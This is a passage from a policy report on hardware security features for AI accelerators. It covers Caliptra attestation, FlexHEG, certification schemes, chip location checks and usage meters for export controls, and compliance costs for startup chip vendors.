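The four founders announced Caliptra in October 2022 through the Open Compute Project, a group of companies that share designs for data-centre hardware. The Open Compute Project's *Cloud Security Integrating Trust Into Every Chip* describes Caliptra as a reusable block for future processors. The block has its own small processor, separate from the rest of the chip. CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware organisation, publishes the circuit design and the code, and its project page lists GPUs and TPUs among the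 intended chips.

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the main specification for version 2.1, and a companion document on the read-only memory describe what happens when the chip powers on:

1. Fuses, which are parts of the chip that can be written only once, hold a random secret in scrambled form. The manufacturer put it there in the factory. Dedicated circuitry unscrambles the secret and moves it to a key vault, where software can use it in calculations but cannot read it.
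2. The first code runs from read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture. It derives the chip's manufacturer identity key from the secret and then clears the secret from the vault. The vendor signs a certificate for the matching public key during manufacture.
3. The code mixes in a second random number, which the owner may burn into other fuses, and derives an owner identity key. This protects the owner if someone copied the first secret before delivery. The manufacturer key signs a certificate for the owner key.
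4. The code loads Caliptra's firmware and checks that both the vendor and the owner have signed it. Normally it also rejects any version older than a minimum recorded in fuses.
5. The code measures the first part of the firmware by computing its hash, a short digital fingerprint. It derives a new key from the old secret and a record that includes this hash and the chip's debug settings. The owner key signs a certificate that lists the measurement.
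6. The first part of the firmware measures the second part in the same way, derives the next key and signs its certificate. It passes on the new secret but withholds its own.

The accelerator's remaining firmware also has to be measured. In one version of the design, the accelerator's own start-up code sends those measurements to Caliptra, so a verifier has to trust that code too. In the other version, Caliptra itself authorises the firmware.

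To check the chip, a verifier sends a random number. The chip signs it with a final key, whose certificate includes the latest measurements, and returns the whole chain of certificates. The verifier begins with the vendor's certificate, which it already trusts, and uses each public key to check the next certificate. It compares the measurements with a list of approved firmware. The signature on the random number shows that the report is new.

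### What one changed byte does

Each layer's secret depends on the secret before it and on the hash of the code about to run:

$$s_1 = F(s_0, H(\text{layer 1})), \qquad s_2 = F(s_1, H(\text{layer 2}))$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting secret, $H$ is the hash and $F$ is a function that mixes its two inputs. A toy version can be worked out by hand. Let each layer of firmware be three bytes, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with hash $H = a + 2b + 3c$. Let $F(s, h)$ be the remainder when $31s + 17h$ is divided by 97, and let $s_0 = 42$.

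| | Layer 1 | Hash | $s_1$ | Layer 2 | Hash | $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine firmware | 5, 8, 2 | 27 | 15 | 7, 1, 4 | 21 | 46 |
| One byte changed in layer 1 | 5, 9, 2 | 29 | 49 | 7, 1, 4 | 21 | 33 |
| One byte changed in layer 2 | 5, 8, 2 | 27 | 15 | 7, 2, 4 | 23 | 80 |

A change in layer 1 alters both secrets, even though layer 2 is unchanged. The altered code receives 49, but it would need 15 to sign as the genuine code. It cannot calculate 15 because the chip erased 42 before the code started. In the toy version, anyone who knew 15 could work backwards to 42, but Caliptra uses a standard cryptographic function that nobody knows how to reverse.

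The measurements matter because a vendor can sign many versions of Caliptra's firmware, including dishonest ones, and Caliptra runs its own firmware only if it is signed. A regulator could reject a report with an unfamiliar hash if it kept its own list of reviewed versions, but it would learn nothing by checking the hash against the vendor's list.

Caliptra also keeps a cumulative record of its own firmware when an operator updates it without restarting the machine. If a chip moves from version A to a flawed version B and then to C, the verifier can see that B ran.

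### Which chips contain it

It is unclear whether any accelerator on sale contains Caliptra. Dark Reading's *Chip Giants Finalize Spec to Bake Security Into Silicon* (2024) reported that companies were building it into chips that would start to appear in 2026. CHIPS Alliance (2025) released the circuit design for version 2.1 in October 2025. If that version also takes about two years to reach products, the first chips to contain Caliptra probably have version 1.x. Axiado says its TCU includes Caliptra, but the TCU is a chip for securing and managing servers, not an accelerator.

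AMD's *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure* advertises a hardware root of trust, device identity and continuous attestation for the company's Helios racks. Either Caliptra or AMD's own design could provide all of these, so the list of features does not show whether the racks use Caliptra. A rule requiring Caliptra would therefore have to make each vendor state which version a chip contains.

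OpenTitan is an older open-source root of trust, launched in 2019 by Google and lowRISC, a British non-profit engineering company. Its first design was a complete security chip that sits on the circuit board beside the processor it protects. A separate chip suits existing accelerators better, because a vendor can redesign a board faster than a processor. But the Caliptra specification warns that a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can bypass a separate chip by inserting a device into the wiring between it and the memory that holds the firmware. Signals inside the accelerator would be much harder to reach. OpenTitan now also has a version that can be built into larger chips. The two projects overlap, and according to CHIPS Alliance (2026), lowRISC is helping to test Caliptra 2.2.

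### What a regime would still have to add

Location verification needs the least extra work, because Caliptra already signs a random number from a verifier. A regime would still need landmark servers, accurate timing and fast enough replies. If signing took 20 milliseconds, it would add 2,000 km to the upper limit on the chip's distance from a server. The verifier could subtract the known signing time, but only if the owner could not make the chip sign faster, for example by speeding up its clock.

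Caliptra can already check a licence's signature. It stores the minimum firmware version in 128 bits of fuses, and a chip might record old licences in a similar way. But a counter of that size that used one bit per weekly licence would run out in less than two and a half years. Caliptra also has no throttle on the accelerator's arithmetic units, so each vendor would have to build one and connect it.

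Metering is further from ready, because a measurement shows which firmware started but not how much work it did afterwards. A vendor would have to add counters that the accelerator's other firmware could not change, and include their totals in the signed report. The totals would also have to survive a loss of power. Caliptra's cumulative record resets at every full restart, so an owner could erase a month of evidence by switching the machine off and on.

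The hardest feature to add is protection against the chip's owner. Caliptra's designers planned for skilled attackers who disturb the power supply, record the chip's electromagnetic emissions or pour liquid nitrogen over the package. They excluded attacks that require removing the package lid. Security Boulevard's *Open Compute Project Unveils Caliptra, a Silicon Root-of-Trust* (2022) notes that the specification does not cover physical countermeasures in the chip's layout either.

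That is a sensible limit for a cloud company protecting its own machines, but a smuggler can open as many packages as he likes. If he could copy a chip's secret without ruining the chip, he could defeat location verification by leaving the copy behind in another device. Each chip has its own secret, so he would have to repeat at least part of the attack for every chip. Later attacks might be easier, because chips of the same class share the key that unscrambles the fuses.

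Physical attacks on attestation can be cheap. In October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors, using a device that cost less than $1,000 to record traffic between the processor and its memory. That device could not reach Caliptra's keys, which stay in a vault inside the chip. But the attack shows how much security can depend on a designer's assumption that nobody will tamper with the hardware.

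An owner might also remove a chip's identity. Caliptra 2.1 has a command that permanently erases the chip's secret, meant for retiring the chip or transferring it to someone else. Nothing in Caliptra stops the rest of the accelerator from computing afterwards. A regime would have to restrict that command, or require vendors to design chips that stop working without an identity.

### The case for a common design

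The simplest argument for Caliptra is that it would save vendors money. Its designers intend companies to use the published circuits and firmware unmodified, so a vendor would not have to design the most delicate part of its security itself. This would help small firms most, though they would still have to pay engineers to fit the block into their chips.

Anyone can also inspect the design. In a review for Microsoft, the security firm NCC Group (2023) examined the read-only code and the firmware. By 13 October 2023, the Caliptra team had fixed every problem in the report. The review does not cover later versions, which contain new code. Public inspection would matter even more in an agreement between states, since China has already asked Nvidia whether location features could serve as back doors. Chinese engineers could read Caliptra's design, but they would still need evidence that the manufactured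 chip matched it.

A common design would also let a regulator write one verification program. At present, a data-centre operator that wants to issue its own identity certificates for its hardware needs a separate arrangement with each vendor. Engineers from Google and AMD are working on a specification to change this, which CHIPS Alliance listed in the programme for an October 2026 conference. The specification would let a chip prove that a new key belongs to it, so that the operator could certify the key. A regulator could use the same method to issue its own certificates, and would then need to rely on the vendor's certificate only when it first enrolled a chip.

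### The case against

Vendors that share a design also share its flaws. If a mistake in Caliptra's read-only code let an attacker forge reports, every vendor's chips with that version would be vulnerable, and no update could correct code fixed in silicon. Separate designs would probably have more flaws in total, but each flaw would expose fewer chips. The value of limiting a flaw to one vendor depends on the regime's purpose. A flaw in one vendor's chips could do less harm to an anti-smuggling rule than a flaw in every vendor's. A limit on training runs could fail in either case, because Google's chips alone could support many large runs.

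The same block can also be more secure in one vendor's chip than in another's. Caliptra lets a manufacturer create the starting secret inside the chip, load it from outside, or combine the two methods. If a factory machine creates the secret, someone at the factory could keep a copy and impersonate the chip later. The specification leaves factory security and much of the block's integration to each vendor. A regulator would therefore have to certify the finished accelerator, because the presence of Caliptra would not be enough to show that it is secure.

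Some of the companies that a regime would regulate also develop the design. All four founders were still partners in the project when CHIPS Alliance released version 2.1. A government that wanted a timing function in the standard would probably need their support. Because the design is open, the government could instead add the function to its own copy, but then there would be two versions to maintain.

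A rule could get most of the benefit without requiring Caliptra by name if it specified the content of the signed report, the format of the certificates and the attacks the chip must withstand. A startup could use Caliptra to meet those requirements, while Nvidia could keep its existing root of trust if it produced the same report. Because vendors could use different designs, a single flaw would also do less damage. The regulator would have to test more designs, but it would have to test each vendor's integration of Caliptra anyway.

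### FlexHEG

Caliptra reports which firmware an accelerator started with. FlexHEG, a tamper-proof enclosure proposed by Petrie and colleagues, is meant to do much of what Caliptra doesn't. Its guarantee processor would check the data going in and out against a rule, and could block the chip if the work broke the rule. It could also stop the chip unless the owner installed a firmware update about every three months, which would give a regulator regular chances to change the rules.

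*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) distinguishes two levels of physical protection. To verify what a chip has done, the enclosure only needs to show evidence of tampering, so that inspectors would notice if an owner opened many enclosures. To guarantee what the chip will do, the enclosure must also disable the accelerator permanently before an attacker can get around the rules.

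The design would be especially useful for in-house accelerators. In the version that Petrie and Aarne favour for stronger guarantees, the guarantee processor controls the accelerator's data path, so a verifier does not have to trust the accelerator's internal operation. Google could write misleading TPU firmware, but the data would still pass through a processor that Google had not designed.

The guarantee processor still has to sit where it can see the accelerator's traffic. Petrie and Aarne suggest modifying the card that connects an accelerator to the network, which another company might be able to do without the vendor's help. But the card would miss traffic on the direct links between TPUs in a pod, so Google would need to put guarantee processors on those links or build an enclosure around many TPUs. Petrie and colleagues allow for several chips in one enclosure, but a full pod has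 9,216.

Building FlexHEG into the accelerators themselves would be more secure but slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that vendors would need one to four years to add it to all leading designs, and that the new chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development. If every vendor began in January 2027, the change would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034. Vendors that had not already included Caliptra would face much of the same delay in adding it. Adding separate hardware to existing accelerators would be faster, but an owner might find it easier to detach.

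Changing only the firmware would be faster still. Petrie and Aarne suggest that such a change might make existing accelerators stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed their authorisation. Auditors could make each renewal depend on evidence that the owner had followed the rules. This would rely entirely on the security already in each chip, so it could start with Nvidia's and AMD's recent GPUs. Google, Amazon and the startups would first have to show that their chips could support it.

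## Certifying that vendors' features are equally strong

Suppose AMD builds Caliptra into its accelerators, Nvidia keeps its own root of trust and Google relies on a security chip in each host computer. A regulator could accept all three designs as equivalent if each proved the same security claim, against the same attacker, in the same tests. Existing certification schemes supply most of the procedure, but they usually assume that the device's owner is honest, and none appears to have a ready-made test for an AI chip's location or meter.

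### From an attacker to a certificate

The process would have six steps:

1. The regulator names the attacker. IAPS distinguishes "minimally adversarial" owners, who spend little on cheating and fear discovery, from "covertly adversarial" ones, such as shell companies, who spend more but still want to stay hidden. "Openly adversarial" owners, such as hostile states, spend heavily and don't mind being caught.
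2. The regulator states a claim that a laboratory can try to disprove. For example, a chip in China must not be able to pass as a chip in Vietnam, even if its owner controls the building and the network. The claim has to cover the landmark servers too. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift a device's estimated position by about 700 km.
3. Experts turn the claim into a protection profile, a list of security requirements for one type of product that leaves the design open. The profile might require a signing key that the owner cannot copy, without saying whether the key sits in the GPU or beside it.
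4. An accredited laboratory tests finished accelerators, using the vendor's source code and design documents. It should buy some of the chips on the open market, because a vendor could prepare a special sample.
5. Inspectors check how the vendor creates keys, loads them in the factory and connects the security block to the rest of the chip.
6. The laboratory reviews the changes in each new firmware version before the regulator adds that version to its approved list. Urgent security fixes would need provisional approval, or the rule would delay them.

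The digital tachograph is a useful precedent because several companies make it and its users have a reason to cheat. EU law requires tachograph makers to certify the recording unit, the motion sensor and the driver cards against published protection profiles. But some drivers still used magnets to feed false information to otherwise sound electronics. A profile for AI chips would therefore have to cover everything external that the chip relies on, such as its clock signal and network connection.

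### What existing schemes test

The vendor normally pays for testing in all four of the schemes that could carry this process.

Common Criteria is an international standard under which laboratories test a product against a protection profile or the vendor's own security claims. It grades the thoroughness of the evaluation from EAL1 to EAL7 and the strength of the attacker assumed in testing from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. Laws can cite these grades directly. For example, EU rules for digital identity wallets, as reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, call for EAL4 and a vulnerability analysis comparable to AVA_VAN.5 for the hardware that protects the wallet's keys. An evaluation at that level often takes a year or more.

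The standard rates an attack by adding points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. On the general scale, an attack that takes one expert up to two months (7 points for time and 6 for expertise) with specialised equipment (4) and public information (0) scores 17. Great difficulty getting access to the device adds 10 points, for a total of 27. A product meets AVA_VAN.5 only if every attack the laboratory finds scores at least 25. The same chip could therefore meet AVA_VAN.5 when the attacker is an outsider but only AVA_VAN.3 when the attacker is its owner, whose unlimited access adds no points and leaves the score at 17.

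A profile for AI chips would have to specify that the attacker owns the device. It should also separate the effort of finding an attack from the effort of repeating it, as the smart card version of the scale does, because a smuggler with thousands of chips has to find the attack only once but repeat it on every chip.

FIPS 140-3 is a US standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that hold keys and encrypt or sign data. SafeLogic's *FIPS 140-3* explains that NIST, the US standards institute, accredits the testing laboratories and that a joint US-Canadian programme reviews their results. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that certification can easily cost $200,000 or more and take 18 to 30 months.

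Modules spend much of that time waiting. One Intel module was on the programme's public list for 341 days up to May 2026 and spent 250 of them waiting for review to begin, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. Lawlor (2025) counted 236 modules in process and estimated that the programme had about 15 staff. The wait may now be shorter, since Archer (2026) reported progress on the backlog in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*.

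FIPS 140-3 would show that a chip protects its key and signs correctly, but not that it replies on time or counts operations accurately. The standard also requires a way to erase keys, which creates the same problem as Caliptra's erase command if the owner is dishonest.

SESIP adapts Common Criteria into a lighter method for evaluating connected devices. Its five levels range from little more than a self-assessment to tests against highly capable attackers, and evaluation at the lower levels probably takes weeks or months. Vendors can reuse the results for a certified component, so one evaluation of Caliptra could save work for several of them. The main gap is that resistance to physical attack is an optional claim, so a chip can have a SESIP certificate even if no laboratory has tried to open it.

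The Open Compute Project's review programme, S.A.F.E., is the closest to current practice in data centres. Cloud companies used to commission their own reviews of suppliers' firmware and generally did not share the results. Microsoft and Google helped set up the programme so that one review could serve many customers. IOActive's *OCP Certified Assessor* says that a review typically takes a few weeks to a couple of months.

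The vendor chooses an approved reviewer, who begins by listing the likely attackers and what they might target. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes up to three scopes for the review. Scope 1 covers flaws in the code, Scope 2 covers how components trust each other, and Scope 3 adds physical attacks. After the vendor fixes the problems, the reviewer tests again and signs a short report tied to the fingerprint of the exact firmware version tested.

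Under the Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023), a report shows that a review took place and what it found, but does not pass or fail the product. The vendor controls publication and can hold back serious findings, typically for up to 90 days. These terms suit a supplier and a customer who want the same thing. A vendor that also owns the chips and is itself under suspicion should not choose the reviewer or decide what the regulator sees.

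A companion list of requirements, S.O.L.I.D., addresses part of this problem. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, a reviewer can use the list to confirm that a product complies. A regulator could add its own requirements for location and metering in the same way.

### Two vendors' location checks

If vendor A's chips answer a location ping with 0.5 milliseconds of delay that the verifier cannot explain, their possible distance from the landmark grows by 50 km, because each millisecond of round trip adds 100 km. If vendor B's chips answer with 5 milliseconds of unexplained delay, their possible distance grows by 500 km. The table assumes the most favourable conditions, with the landmark next to the data centre and no other delay.

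| Data centre | Nearest forbidden territory | Can A rule it out? | Can B rule it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | China, over 1,500 km | yes | yes |
| Tokyo | Russia or China, about 1,000 km | yes | yes |
| Seoul | China, about 360 km | yes | no |
| Hanoi | China, under 200 km | yes | no |
| Taipei | mainland China, under 200 km | yes | no |
| Gdansk | Russia (Kaliningrad), about 65 km | barely | no |

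The Seoul row leaves out North Korea, which is about 50 km away and would be a problem for A too. The distances also have to be measured to the border. IAPS mentions Qingdao, a Chinese city about 600 km from Seoul, and B would pass if that were the nearest point in China. Neither vendor could show that a chip was in Singapore rather than in Johor, across a narrow strait, which would matter if a licence named one country.

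The margins shrink when the landmark is farther away. In IAPS's example of a data centre in Tokyo and a landmark in Osaka, real network timings put the chip within 933 km of Osaka. That barely excludes China, whose nearest corner is about 960 km away. Adding vendor A's 50 km would bring that corner into range, and adding vendor B's 500 km would bring in Shanghai. Both vendors would need a landmark closer to Tokyo.

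Suppose the regulator subtracted 5 milliseconds from each of B's reply times. If an owner then found a way to eliminate the delay, a chip in Nanning, a Chinese city about 320 km from Hanoi, could pass as one in Hanoi. Near that border, the regulator therefore has to accept either false alarms if it doesn't subtract the delay or missed diversions if it does.

A complete measure must therefore include, for each location, the share of honest chips that fail the check and the share of diverted chips that pass it. Suppose 100 of 100,000 chips have been diverted, and a check misses 1% of diverted chips and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. It would flag 99 diverted chips and 1,998 honest ones. If the false alarm rate were 20%, investigators would have nearly 20,000 honest chips to clear. Repeating the check would help if brief congestion caused the false alarms, but not if a site's connection was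 always slow. IAPS suggests that more than half of honest checks might fail if the regulator assumed that signals could travel at the speed of light in a vacuum.

A laboratory could test the rate of missed diversions by simulating them. If it ran $n$ independent trials and the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no miss at all would be

$$0.99^n.$$

A feature that misses 1% of diversions would have only about a 5% chance of catching all of 300 simulated ones, so 300 trials without a miss would be fairly good evidence that the miss rate is below 1%. The trials would have to use the best method available to the attacker named in the profile, because a smuggler would not choose a method at random. Testers would measure the false alarm rate on chips that have not been diverted, at many ordinary sites over several weeks.

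A and B would be equivalent wherever both met the same two limits. A certificate could therefore approve B's timing check for Kuala Lumpur and Tokyo but require inspections in Hanoi and Gdansk.

The laboratory would also have to use the same measuring stations for both vendors. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* placed a machine with an Nvidia B200 within 79 km of the nearest station, but one with an older V100 only within 298 km. The difference came from the machines' distance to the stations, not from the chips. The experiment timed the machines' network connections and did not have the GPUs sign anything.

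Signing can add far more delay than in the example. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured a full attestation of an Intel processor and an Nvidia H200 at 1.16 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 31 milliseconds. At 100 km per millisecond, the standard deviation alone corresponds to 3,100 km. A vendor would therefore need a short, separate reply designed for timing, rather than its existing attestation service.

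### Two vendors' meters

Meters are harder to compare because a GPU and a TPU do the same arithmetic in different ways. A GPU carries out instructions, many of which multiply small blocks of numbers. Its meter could count those instructions and multiply the total by the number of operations in each. A TPU does most of its work in a systolic array, a grid of multipliers through which numbers move in step, with each cell passing its result to the next. The simplest meter for a TPU would count the cycles while the grid is running and multiply by the number of cells.

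That method also counts cells that do no useful work. If a program put a block of 100 by 100 numbers on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, it would use 61% of the cells, and the meter would record about 64% more operations than the program needed. GPUs waste some capacity in the same way, but usually in smaller blocks.

The profile would therefore have to define an operation before anyone could compare two meters. It would need rules for counting operations on numbers of different bit lengths, multiplications by zero that a chip skips, and repeated work. For example, developers often calculate intermediate results twice to save memory, and common estimates of training compute leave out the second calculation.

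The laboratory could then run the same programs on both chips, work out the correct totals mathematically and compare them with the signed ones. Overcounting can make a legal training run seem to exceed the limit, but the regulator could correct for it if the TPU's meter always overstated a certain kind of work by the same proportion. Undercounting can let an illegal run go unnoticed. It is more serious because an owner could write programs to exploit it, so the laboratory should try to write such programs too. It should also run jobs across many chips to check that the combined total leaves nothing out and counts nothing twice.

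Two meters with different errors could still enforce a limit equally well. Suppose a training run is limited to $10^{26}$ operations, and tests show that vendor A's meter never misses more than 1% of operations and vendor B's never more than 10%. The regulator could investigate A's customers when their recorded total reaches $9.9 \times 10^{25}$ and B's at $9 \times 10^{25}$. B's customers would face more false alarms, but neither group could exceed the limit unnoticed.

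### Doubts about accelerator security

Several researchers doubt that current accelerators could pass a demanding test. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude that security features inside AI chips face unsolved technical problems and "severe security challenges". One difficulty is that a country may not trust the other side's suppliers. The researchers warn that insecure chips may need replacing, and expect states to be able to get around on-chip checks until there is much more research. Their proposals include public contests to break the designs, and a way to compare a scan of a finished chip with its published design.

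Ansari points to Intel's SGX, a protected area inside its processors that researchers have defeated repeatedly. He also notes that if a cryptographic method built into hardware becomes unsafe, the owner may have to replace the hardware. Kondziela and colleagues, who review products professionally, write that they needed only a short time to show that physical attacks on an unnamed device's start-up checks were plausible.

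These are mostly general judgements, and the most pessimistic ones are about an agreement between rival states. They do not show how much it would cost a smuggler to defeat a location check on a particular accelerator. A certificate should include that estimate and specify the assumed attacker, because a chip that costs $20,000 to defeat might be secure enough against smugglers but useless against a state.

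Ansari argues that the aim should be to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than prevent it. The certificate would then depend on someone examining chips after they are sold. Avellar and Grunewald describe a cheap way to do this, in which BIS picks serial numbers at random and gives the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. This is meant to show that the chips are still in the country, but a laboratory could also check them for tampering. The extra work would probably be small, because data centres already swap out faulty chips. One American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 GPUs each year.

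The examiners would have to check more than labels. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that smugglers showed inspectors replica servers with copied serial-number stickers. Asking a working chip to sign a random number would be a better test.

### Who would issue the certificate

Avellar and Grunewald consider three possible verifiers for export rules: BIS, the exporters, and private auditors that BIS accredits. No accreditation system for such auditors exists yet. Testing chips also takes different skills from counting them in a data centre, and NIST already accredits laboratories for similar work. A sensible division would have BIS name the attacker and state the claim, and NIST write the profile, accredit the laboratories and issue the certificates.

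The vendor could pay for the test, but NIST should collect the fee and assign the laboratory, because vendors could otherwise look for the most lenient one. This matters most for in-house accelerators under a training limit, because the same company would design the chip, own it and pay for the test. In an agreement between states, each government would also want a laboratory it trusted to test the other side's chips.

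The timetable is a reason to start with a lighter review. Under the June text of the Chip Security Act, Commerce would have one year to issue its final rule, while a new FIPS certificate could take 18 to 30 months. Commerce could begin with a S.A.F.E. review against a fixed list of requirements that covers physical attacks. It could reserve a full Common Criteria evaluation for the next generation of chips, whose hardware vendors could still change if the laboratory found a flaw.

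### Withdrawing a certificate

A certificate can become wrong even if the product hasn't changed, because someone may find a better attack. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which sets out the EU's Common Criteria scheme, has rules for monitoring certified products, handling new vulnerabilities and suspending certificates. Under an amendment by the European Commission, if a product fails a reassessment, the certifier should withdraw its certificate and may issue another with a different scope. Similarly, B's chips could lose their approval for Tokyo but keep it for Kuala Lumpur.

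Withdrawal can stop a vendor from exporting more chips under the old certificate, but it does nothing by itself to the chips already in use. What should happen to those depends on the flaw:

- If the flaw is in the firmware, the vendor issues a new version. After a deadline, the regulator removes the old version from its approved list, and any chip still running it fails the check.
- If somebody has copied one chip's key, the regulator rejects that key and inspects the owner.
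- If the vendor's own certificate-signing key has leaked, every chip that depends on it has to enrol again under a new key, with an inspector present for at least a sample.
- If the flaw is in the silicon, no update can fix it. The regulator would have to stop relying on those chips' replies and use physical audits until the owners retired them.

The firmware remedy works only if owners cannot reinstall the old version. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says the H100's protection against this is probably not secure enough and that new chips could be needed.

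A regulator might hesitate to withdraw a certificate from a dominant vendor. By late 2025, Nvidia had shipped Blackwell chips equivalent to about 6.4 million H100s, and a flaw in their silicon could suddenly require audits at hundreds of sites. The rule should set the deadlines and the replacement checks in advance, and make the vendor pay for the audits. It should also require vendors to tell the regulator about a serious flaw immediately and in confidence, even if they delay publication for 90 days. Otherwise the regulator could spend those 90 days accepting replies that the vendor already knew were unreliable.

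## Keeping compliance affordable for startups

Certifying a chip costs a startup about as much as it costs Nvidia, but the startup has far fewer chips to spread the cost over. The cost of location verification is manageable. A startup whose chip already holds a suitable signing key could probably write the firmware for around $1 million, while designing an accelerator can cost hundreds of millions. The cost would become serious if the startup had to run its own landmark servers, or if it learned after finishing a design that the chip lacked a required part.

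### The small vendors

The table shows six North American startups as of early 2026. Ownership in this business changes quickly, and hardly any of these companies publish shipment figures.

| Vendor | Ownership | What it sells | Public sign of volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | independent | systems and cloud access | OpenAI agreed to take 750 megawatts of capacity |
| Groq | independent, but Nvidia licensed its technology and hired its founder | mostly cloud access | planned to have 108,000 chips running by March 2025 |
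| SambaNova | independent, with Intel as an investor | systems and cloud access | none |
| Tenstorrent | independent | cards, workstations and design licences | none |
| Etched | independent | servers for one type of AI model | none |
| d-Matrix | independent | inference cards, often through server builders | none |

MatX and Positron also design accelerators.

A startup that rents out chips in its own foreign data centres could use the Chip Security Act's option for American companies that keep secure control of their hardware. It would need a good inventory and careful repair records, but perhaps no new firmware. A startup that sells cards through server builders loses track of them much sooner, so it would have to pay for timing checks or audits. Tenstorrent even sells single cards on its website.

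### What each part costs

The best-known cost estimate is still the one from IAPS, which is under $1 million over several years for a software location scheme. Transformer also reports less than $1 million for the firmware update, but that figure comes from IAPS too, so it does not confirm the estimate. IAPS does not sell chips, but it favours location verification.

The estimate looks tight even on the institute's own numbers. IAPS estimates, in a footnote it calls extremely tentative, that a landmark server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, and that several dozen would be needed at most. Fifty servers over three years would cost between $375,000 and $1.1 million, which at the top end leaves nothing for firmware. More servers may be needed, since a later IAPS technical note cites research that used 80 landmarks to locate machines in Europe to within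 100 km. If six regions each needed 80, running the servers would cost roughly $1 million to $3 million a year. That is close to the bottom of Avellar and Grunewald's range for landmarks, $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) gives little information about what the bill would cost vendors. It estimates that the March version would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031, for ten more staff at BIS, but it does not estimate engineering costs. Exporters already need a licence for these chips and have no right to one, so under federal budget law a new licence condition does not count as a mandate on business. The office assessed only one private duty, which was for companies that do not need a licence to supply information on request. It expected this to cost the whole private sector less than $214 million a year,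 the level at which a mandate counts as large.

Interested parties have described the cost without giving figures. The chipmakers' trade association, SIA (2026), calls the features "complex, costly, and unproven". The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, calls timing checks a low-cost deterrent, though it accepts that tamper-proof hardware would need much more research. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) argues that responsible companies would bear the cost while smugglers found ways around the checks, but does not estimate that cost.

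| Part of the cost | Published figure | Does it grow with sales? |
|---|---|---|
| Security design and components | Caliptra is free; sellers of commercial designs seldom publish prices | hardly |
| Integration and testing | under $1 million for location firmware; none for new hardware | hardly |
| Certification | $200,000 or more for a FIPS certificate | with each new design |
| Keys and updates | no public figure | slightly |
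| Landmark servers | under $1 million over several years, or up to $12.5 million a year | with the number of regions |
| Reporting and legal work | no figure per company | with the number of customers and sites |

Legal work may be the hardest compliance cost to predict. The November 2026 export rule already requires chip designers to determine whether they count as "approved" or "authorized", and a startup might have one export lawyer or none to do this. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for some designers that are neither.

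### Spreading a fixed cost

Let $F$ be the fixed cost of compliance, $N$ the number of chips that share it and $v$ the extra cost of each chip, such as loading its key. The cost per chip is

$$c = \frac{F}{N} + v.$$

Suppose that $F$ is $5 million, enough for a new security block, its testing and a certificate. This figure is an illustration, not a published estimate. Ignoring $v$, a vendor that sells 2 million chips pays $2.50 per chip, while one that sells 5,000 pays $1,000 per chip.

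The effect of that $1,000 charge depends on the product's price. A Cerebras system holds one wafer-sized chip and costs perhaps $2 million, so the charge would add 0.05%. On a $10,000 inference card, it would add 10%. Tenstorrent has listed cards for less than $1,500, and if a rule covered them, adding $1,000 to each could end the product line.

Running its own landmark servers would be worse for a startup, because the cost recurs every year. On Avellar and Grunewald's figures, a startup with 5,000 chips abroad and its own network would pay $500 to $2,500 per chip a year. If all vendors shared the same network across 2 million chips, it would cost $1.25 to $6.25 per chip a year.

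The cost of inspections, by contrast, depends mostly on the number of sites. In *Tracking AI Chips*, CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios and found none in which physical inspections detected more diverted chips per dollar than timing. That result may not hold for a startup that has only a handful of foreign customers and has to write its own firmware. If a visit cost $15,000 and each site needed four a year, inspections would cost $60,000 per site annually. Firmware at $1 million, spread over four years, costs $250,000 annually before any landmarks. With four sites or fewer, the startup would spend less on inspections.

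CSET would let companies choose any method that is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Video tours and mailed-in chips would be cheaper for a startup, but CSET judged neither secure enough.

### When the design is already final

A startup can change firmware after selling a chip, but it cannot add a missing key store or protected counter. Once it sends the finished design to the foundry, the first chips take several months to come back, and testing and volume production take several more.

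If the president signed the Chip Security Act on 31 December 2026, Commerce's recommendations would be due on 29 July 2027. A startup that finalised its design in June 2027 would therefore have to guess the recommendations. Its chip might go on sale in mid-2028, six months after the final rule was due. If the chip lacked a necessary circuit and the next design took two years, the startup could not offer a compliant product until mid-2030. Nvidia brings out a new data-centre design about once a year and sells several at a time, so a similar mistake would harm it much less.

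Huizenga's June text reduces this risk for location checks because it does not direct Commerce to require hardware changes for them. A startup whose chip had no signing key could use audits until its next design. It could not have the host computer's processor sign instead because, according to the technical note from IAPS, the processor should only pass on messages the accelerator has signed. If the host did the signing, an owner could keep it in Malaysia and send the accelerator to China undetected.

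Metering and licensing have no such protection and depend much more on new circuits. A government that wants them should publish the hardware requirements at least one design cycle before they take effect, which CSIS estimates at two to three years.

### Evidence from other regulated products

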